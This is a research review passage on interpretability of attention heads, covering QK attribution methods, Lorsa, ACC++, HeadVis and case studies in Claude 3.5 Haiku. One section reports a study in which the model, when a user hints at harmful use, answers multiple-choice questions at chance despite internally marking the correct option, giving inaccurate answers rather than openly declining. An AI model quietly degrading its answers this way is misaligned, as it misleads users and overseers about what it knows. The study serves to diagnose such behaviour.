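The earlier graphs had linear edges because transcoders replaced the MLPs. In the new graphs, the edges pass through the real MLPs, and the team measures them with gradients, the rate at which the target changes for a tiny change in the source. An MLP is nonlinear, so that rate may be quite different for another text, or for a larger change in the same text. Kamath and colleagues warn that the attributions could be uninterpretable or hold only for the prompt they were studying. The July graphs explain more about attention than the March ones but give weaker evidence wherever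 an MLP is involved, so it is more important to test them by intervening in the real model.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) used an alternative to adding features at every layer. They kept cross-layer transcoders and measured a head's share of an edge by blocking every path through that head and recording how much of the edge was lost. This gives a total for each head without listing the paths, although a path through two heads counts towards both. The method took several hours per graph on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

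Draye and colleagues cut this to minutes by retraining the model to attend to far fewer words. The retrained GPT-2 used 0.22% of its possible attention links, with almost no loss in prediction. Explaining 90% of an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads on average, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", they found a mechanism consistent with the one Kamath and colleagues had described for antonyms. This mildly supports both results, but a retrained model is a different network, and its simpler circuits may differ from the original's.

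In a more recent alternative, *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) treat both attention heads and MLPs as lookup tables that select stored values and add them up. They fix each selection as it was on the prompt, which turns the whole model into a linear graph, and trace backwards through it. The routes they recovered matched known circuits, including whether information entered a head through its query, key or value. Their scores for how strongly components interact also predicted the effects of removing components in models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

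### Earlier and rival ways of taking attention apart

Kamath and colleagues say the closest earlier work had already multiplied out the attention score for the indirect-object task, in which a model reads something like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary". That work relied on a list of important heads that other researchers had compiled by hand, so the growing number of paths was not a problem. Head loadings are the more original part of the July method because they let researchers find the relevant heads on a prompt that nobody has studied.

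QK attributions still use the model's own heads as units, and these may be the wrong units. Kissane and colleagues estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 Small have several unrelated roles. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for each attention layer, called Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It has many small heads, about 6,000 in place of a layer's original 12 in Pythia-160M, and only a few are active at any word. Each Lorsa head reads and writes along a single direction, so what it copies is simple to describe. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads.

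Lorsa doesn't break the QK circuit into smaller parts. Its 6,000 heads share 96 QK circuits, each as large as an original one, and performance dropped when He and colleagues tried to shrink them. They list this as a significant limitation. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble with single-direction QK features, so two quite different approaches have failed to compress the computation that determines where a head attends. The training setups may be the cause. Another possibility is that this computation usually depends on many directions at once, in which case a long list of pairs may be hard to avoid.

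The two methods can be combined, since a Lorsa head's attention score can also be expanded into contributions from pairs of features. In April 2026 the interpretability website Neuronpedia released a public tool that combines them for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the tool's graphs contain both transcoder features and Lorsa heads, and that selecting a Lorsa head shows the features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention.

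ACC++, described by Franco, Rohr and colleagues in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), accounts for the competition between words directly and requires no SAE. It splits the matrix W into matched pairs of query and key directions using singular value decomposition, and splits the residual stream according to which earlier head or MLP layer wrote each part. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate cause. ACC++ estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight after softmax, taking all the competing words into account, so a candidate that raised the scores of "chef" and "waiter" equally would get no credit. It then removes the strongest candidates one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold, and the removed candidates are the explanation. ACC++ also handles rotary encoding, by applying the rotation to the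 token vectors before the analysis.

The resulting circuits are small. For the indirect-object task in Gemma-2-2B, they averaged 215 edges, compared with 7,086 for the method's predecessor. ACC++ does not break down each component's contribution along a direction, and nothing guarantees that this contribution corresponds to one recognisable concept. Franco and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each signal and tested whether it fitted the signal's strongest examples better than random text. It did for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small and 50% in Pythia-160M, but for only 31% in Gemma-2-2B, by far the largest model. Three models from different families can't establish a trend, but the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on a model the size of Claude. SAE features have an advantage here because their training encourages interpretability. *Decomposing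 Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents another SAE-free method, which finds matching query and key features without any training.

Researchers outside Anthropic can now compute QK attributions, with some effort. The *headvis* code, Anthropic's public release of its HeadVis tool, specifies a function that splits the attention between two words into feature pairs. Users have to supply their own SAE or transcoder and fill in most of the server code, and Anthropic doesn't maintain the repository. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced a hosted version covering more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, although the outputs it describes are attention patterns and summary measures of each head. The standard version of circuit tracing still freezes attention, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from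 November, describes the method that way.

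## July 2025 to 2026: what was found in real attention heads, and what stayed unexplained

Kamath and colleagues applied the new method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts that the March 2025 graphs had only partly explained. They usually checked an explanation by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature inside the model to see whether the output changes.

### Why the model attends to "Sally"

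In the Aunt Sally text, a small set of heads carried the information from "Sally" to the second "Aunt". These heads gave high scores to names in general, and even higher scores to names of aunts and uncles.

"Sally" isn't specifically an aunt's name, so the model had to mark it as one in this text. The team found other heads that attend from the first "Sally" back to the "Aunt" just before it. Most of their attention score came from "first name" features at "Sally" matching "title preceding name" features at "Aunt", which are also active on words like "Mr." These heads wrote the information that the previous word was "Aunt" onto "Sally", where the later heads could match it. This is the induction mechanism known from toy models, except that part of the match depends on a category (names of aunts and uncles) instead of an exact word.

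To test this, the team weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in the QK circuits of the heads with the highest loadings. The heads could still have copied "Sally" if they had attended to it. The model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is good evidence that these features help determine where the heads attend.

The team had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers compensate by attending to it instead. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to steer fewer than half as many, which fits that explanation. If they are right, removing a single head and seeing no effect is weak evidence that the head was idle.

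The account leaves out word order. If a text mentions several people with titles, "Sally" should attend to the nearest title, and the team did not explain how the model does this.

In a variant of the prompt, the text is about Aunt Mary Sue and breaks off at "Aunt Mary", and the model continues with "Sue". Two separate matches contributed to the attention score. "Mary" features matched "token after 'Mary'" features, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross-pairings contributed little, so no single query-key match can summarise the score. Kamath and colleagues call even this account "a dramatic oversimplification", because several other kinds of pair also contributed.

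### French antonyms and multiple choice

The model completes the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand" ("big"). Ameisen and colleagues had guessed that certain heads turn a concept into its opposite, but could not say what activated those heads. The new traces led to a limited set of heads whose scores depended partly on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. Weakening the "opposite" features made the model start predicting words close in meaning to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

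On the question about the end of World War II, the important heads attended to the option whose tokens carried a "correct answer" feature. These heads attended more to correct answers in every context, especially when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. When the team weakened the feature on option B and injected it into A or C, the model's answer changed.

The graph suggested that the "correct answer" feature came from a feature for 1945 as the end of the war and from features on the question, but error nodes hid most of what arrived from other words. The method therefore showed how the model selects an option it has already marked as correct, but not how it decides which one to mark, which is arguably the more interesting part.

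### How the model checks that a banana is yellow

The clearest demonstration that attention can be central to a computation came from the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" The model answers "Yes", but changes its answer to "No" if "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model reaches its answer in the expected way, by working out the colour of a banana and comparing it with the colour in the question.

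They traced the "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" to a feature for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from the word "banana", but through different heads. One set, which the team named concordance heads, carried the information in the yellow case, and another, the discordance heads, carried it in the red case. The inputs themselves did not differ in any way that would explain the different answers.

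The QK attributions explained the switch. Yellow and banana features together raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while red and banana features did the reverse. Whichever heads attended to "banana" then output a signal marking the statement as plausible or discordant. A graph with frozen attention would have left out the comparison between fruit and colour.

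The team tested this on the yellow prompt by weakening one "yellow" feature and strengthening one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of just one of these heads could also flip the answer.

Turning a "No" into a "Yes" with the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning a "Yes" into a "No" with the discordance heads. The team suggests that a statement may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while failing one is enough to reject it. For example, a person can reject 24 × 4 = 1,023,331 from its size alone. This explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test it separately.

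The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model judges whether 18 + 5 = 23, the "23" carries features for numbers five apart, and these match the "5". If the question has a 6 instead, the signs of the contributions reverse. The team again saw no clear sign that the model first computes the sum. This absence is weaker evidence than the steering result, because error nodes can hide a computation, as they had in the multiple-choice case. However, Kamath and colleagues cite earlier work on open models that also found separate mechanisms for checking an answer and computing one.

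### Follow-ups on the "correct answer" feature

The multiple-choice result has had the most follow-up. Kamath edited a study by Purvi Goel and three colleagues, published in November 2025 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary notes. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-option questions. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

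In 93% of cases, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one, but the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to the right option. Goel and colleagues traced this to a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers something else. It acted on the query side, lowering the attention score of tokens with "harm detection" features. Weakening this feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

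With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. This fits the team's description of muddled attention better than it fits a model that consistently picks the wrong answer, although a mixture of withheld and honest answers could also average near half. The base model, which has not had the training that turns it into an assistant, kept its 100% accuracy under the same pressure, so that training must have either created the mechanism or put an existing one to a new use.

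Some of the results remain unexplained. Weakening "harm detection" on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The part of the activations that the team's features did not capture also interacted with the "refuse and redirect" feature in ways the team could not fully describe.

Other models carry a similar mark of correctness. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers on the residual streams of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at the line break after each option. From the middle layers onwards, the classifiers predicted the model's choice well. A classifier trained on school science questions also worked almost perfectly on a simple task about colours. When the researchers shuffled the letters, they could read the chosen option's position right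 after the last option, but its letter only near the point of answering.

A critic argues in *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* that such a feature can't be the whole explanation. When the options come before the question, a model can't yet determine which one is correct as it reads them, and later words can't change what it computed at earlier ones. Yet some Llama 3 models do well in both orders, and in the post's tests, nearly the same heads contributed most to the answer either way. The critic grants that two mechanisms could share the same heads, and that a model could still use the feature in some cases.

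This suggests that "attends to the correct answer" describes these heads too narrowly. It doesn't contradict the steering results, which came from a prompt with the question first.

### What the same heads do on ordinary text

All of these studies start from a prompt and label each head by what it does on that prompt. HeadVis instead starts from a head and shows the texts in a broad dataset on which that head is most active. Kamath was one of its three core contributors. The case studies again use Claude 3.5 Haiku.

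None of the texts that most strongly activated the multiple-choice head were multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found it active on other tasks, including sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers. In each case it copied content from the word it attended to. The key-side features marked some content as relevant, and the query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce content of that kind. This fits the critic's result well, since a head that can match many kinds of marking features does not have to rely on one that marks correctness.

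The features were quite different from case to case, so the head might have one general job or many similar ones. The team took the "correct answer" feature and looked for other features that the head's key weights map to nearly the same place. They found other markers of relevant content. These point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, but the head treats them as alike. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single job, but they had looked at only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest.

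An induction head was easier to explain. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The query side had a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key side had one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would, but its matching was looser. Other heads of this kind match words across languages, or the first item of one list with the first item of another.

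A third head, which earlier work had studied for its role in measuring the width of a line of text, turned out to have three unrelated jobs:

- It attends from one line break to an earlier one, which is the behaviour already known.
- It joins the parts of long words that the model splits into tokens, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- It joins the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776".

The three jobs also formed separate clusters in the head's internal activations, but the team's first description of the third job was wrong. The model splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in this way, yet when the team tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The feature pairs gave no reason to expect this cutoff, which shows that they can fit every example a researcher looks at without predicting how the head will behave on others.

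### The head that picks the odd one out

The fourth head mostly attends between places, people and teams, but it seemed to suppress attention between those that belong together. In one text it attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In a sentence the researchers wrote, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi instead of Modrić, who did play for Real Madrid.

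Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences, each stating that five cities are in one country when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If its attention didn't depend on geography, this would happen about 20% of the time.

They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated vectors and −1 for opposite vectors. After they subtracted the averages, a country's query had a mean similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's weights act on it, a country and its cities have a similarity of +0.17. The head's weights reverse this relationship, which directly explains the result on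 the test sentences.

Ordinary text was messier. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. The QK attribution showed an Ivory Coast feature matching a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had attended to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambian features onto "a". Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 when the team replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and to 0.10 when they replaced it with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital.

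The swap supports the idea of suppression, but the starting value was unusually high. The median across the other 51 African countries the team tried was 0.27, still well above Zambia's figure. Most countries produced much less attention than Ivory Coast, and suppression alone doesn't explain why.

The team considers this head only partly understood, since many of its strongest examples don't fit the pattern. Some aren't about places, and in others all the places come from one region, with no odd one out. The team thinks it has isolated part of what the head does with places. The Zambian example also shows why reading attention patterns by eye can fail, because a reader can't tell from the word "a" that it carries a Zambian feature.

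### Obstacles to a full account of attention

Nobody can yet divide an attention layer into readable units as well as transcoders divide MLP layers. Luger and colleagues think the right units would roughly resemble heads, but they don't know what such units are like in general, so they study real heads as a stand-in.

The easiest difficulty to overcome seems to be that some heads, such as the line-width head, do several jobs. A head can write in many directions, so later layers can separate its jobs using that head's output alone, whereas a neuron writes in only one direction, so separating its meanings requires other neurons. The team has suggested, but not tried, replacing the line-width head with three simpler heads and checking that together they reproduce its output.

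A single behaviour may also be spread over several heads, none of which makes sense alone, which researchers call attention superposition. The team suspects that this happens but has no confirmed example from a real language model. Many heads needed steering in the Aunt Sally test, but that doesn't confirm superposition, because the heads could duplicate one another and each make sense alone.

Better units would still not solve everything, because some behaviours may be irreducibly high-rank, meaning that they depend on many independent directions. One can describe a single direction by listing what activates it, but the multiple-choice head may have no comparably short description, even if it has only one job. In existing substitutes such as Lorsa, each unit writes in a single direction. This lets them separate unrelated jobs, but it also splits a general behaviour such as copying into many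 pieces.

Luger and colleagues still write, "We're optimistic about interpreting attention." They found clear examples of most of these obstacles without much searching, and researchers can now try a new method on a specific head with known behaviour. This is a fair reason to expect progress, but the heads they explained best were an induction head, which is a type researchers had understood for years, and an early-layer head that they chose because its jobs separated cleanly. They say middle-layer heads are typically harder to read, and they could not fully explain the multiple-choice head or the odd-one-out head.

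In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questions whether researchers need to find new units at all. Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic examples of neurons with unrelated meanings, and that most neurons are understandable as they are. The argument concerns neurons, and the evidence from attention heads is mixed. The multiple-choice head seemed to do unrelated things but may have one general function, while joining the parts of a year has no obvious connection with measuring a line.

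### Where the work stood in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from the goal that this research served. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted actions. It also continues some basic research on how models think and generalise. Jack Lindsey was also the corresponding author on the July 2025 paper.

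Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results.

After HeadVis, Kamath next published a June 2026 note with Kevin Der and Ben Thompson in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026). The note is about turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, not attention heads. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented an improved tool in *Circuits Updates* for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

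Tracing attention could still be useful for the new priorities. The harmful-intent study traced an unwanted change in behaviour to a cause in the QK circuit and largely reversed it by steering one feature. But that study, the July 2025 cases and the four heads in HeadVis all involved Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much older and weaker model than Claude Mythos 5.2. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is far better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Nobody has published comparable case studies for a model of that kind.
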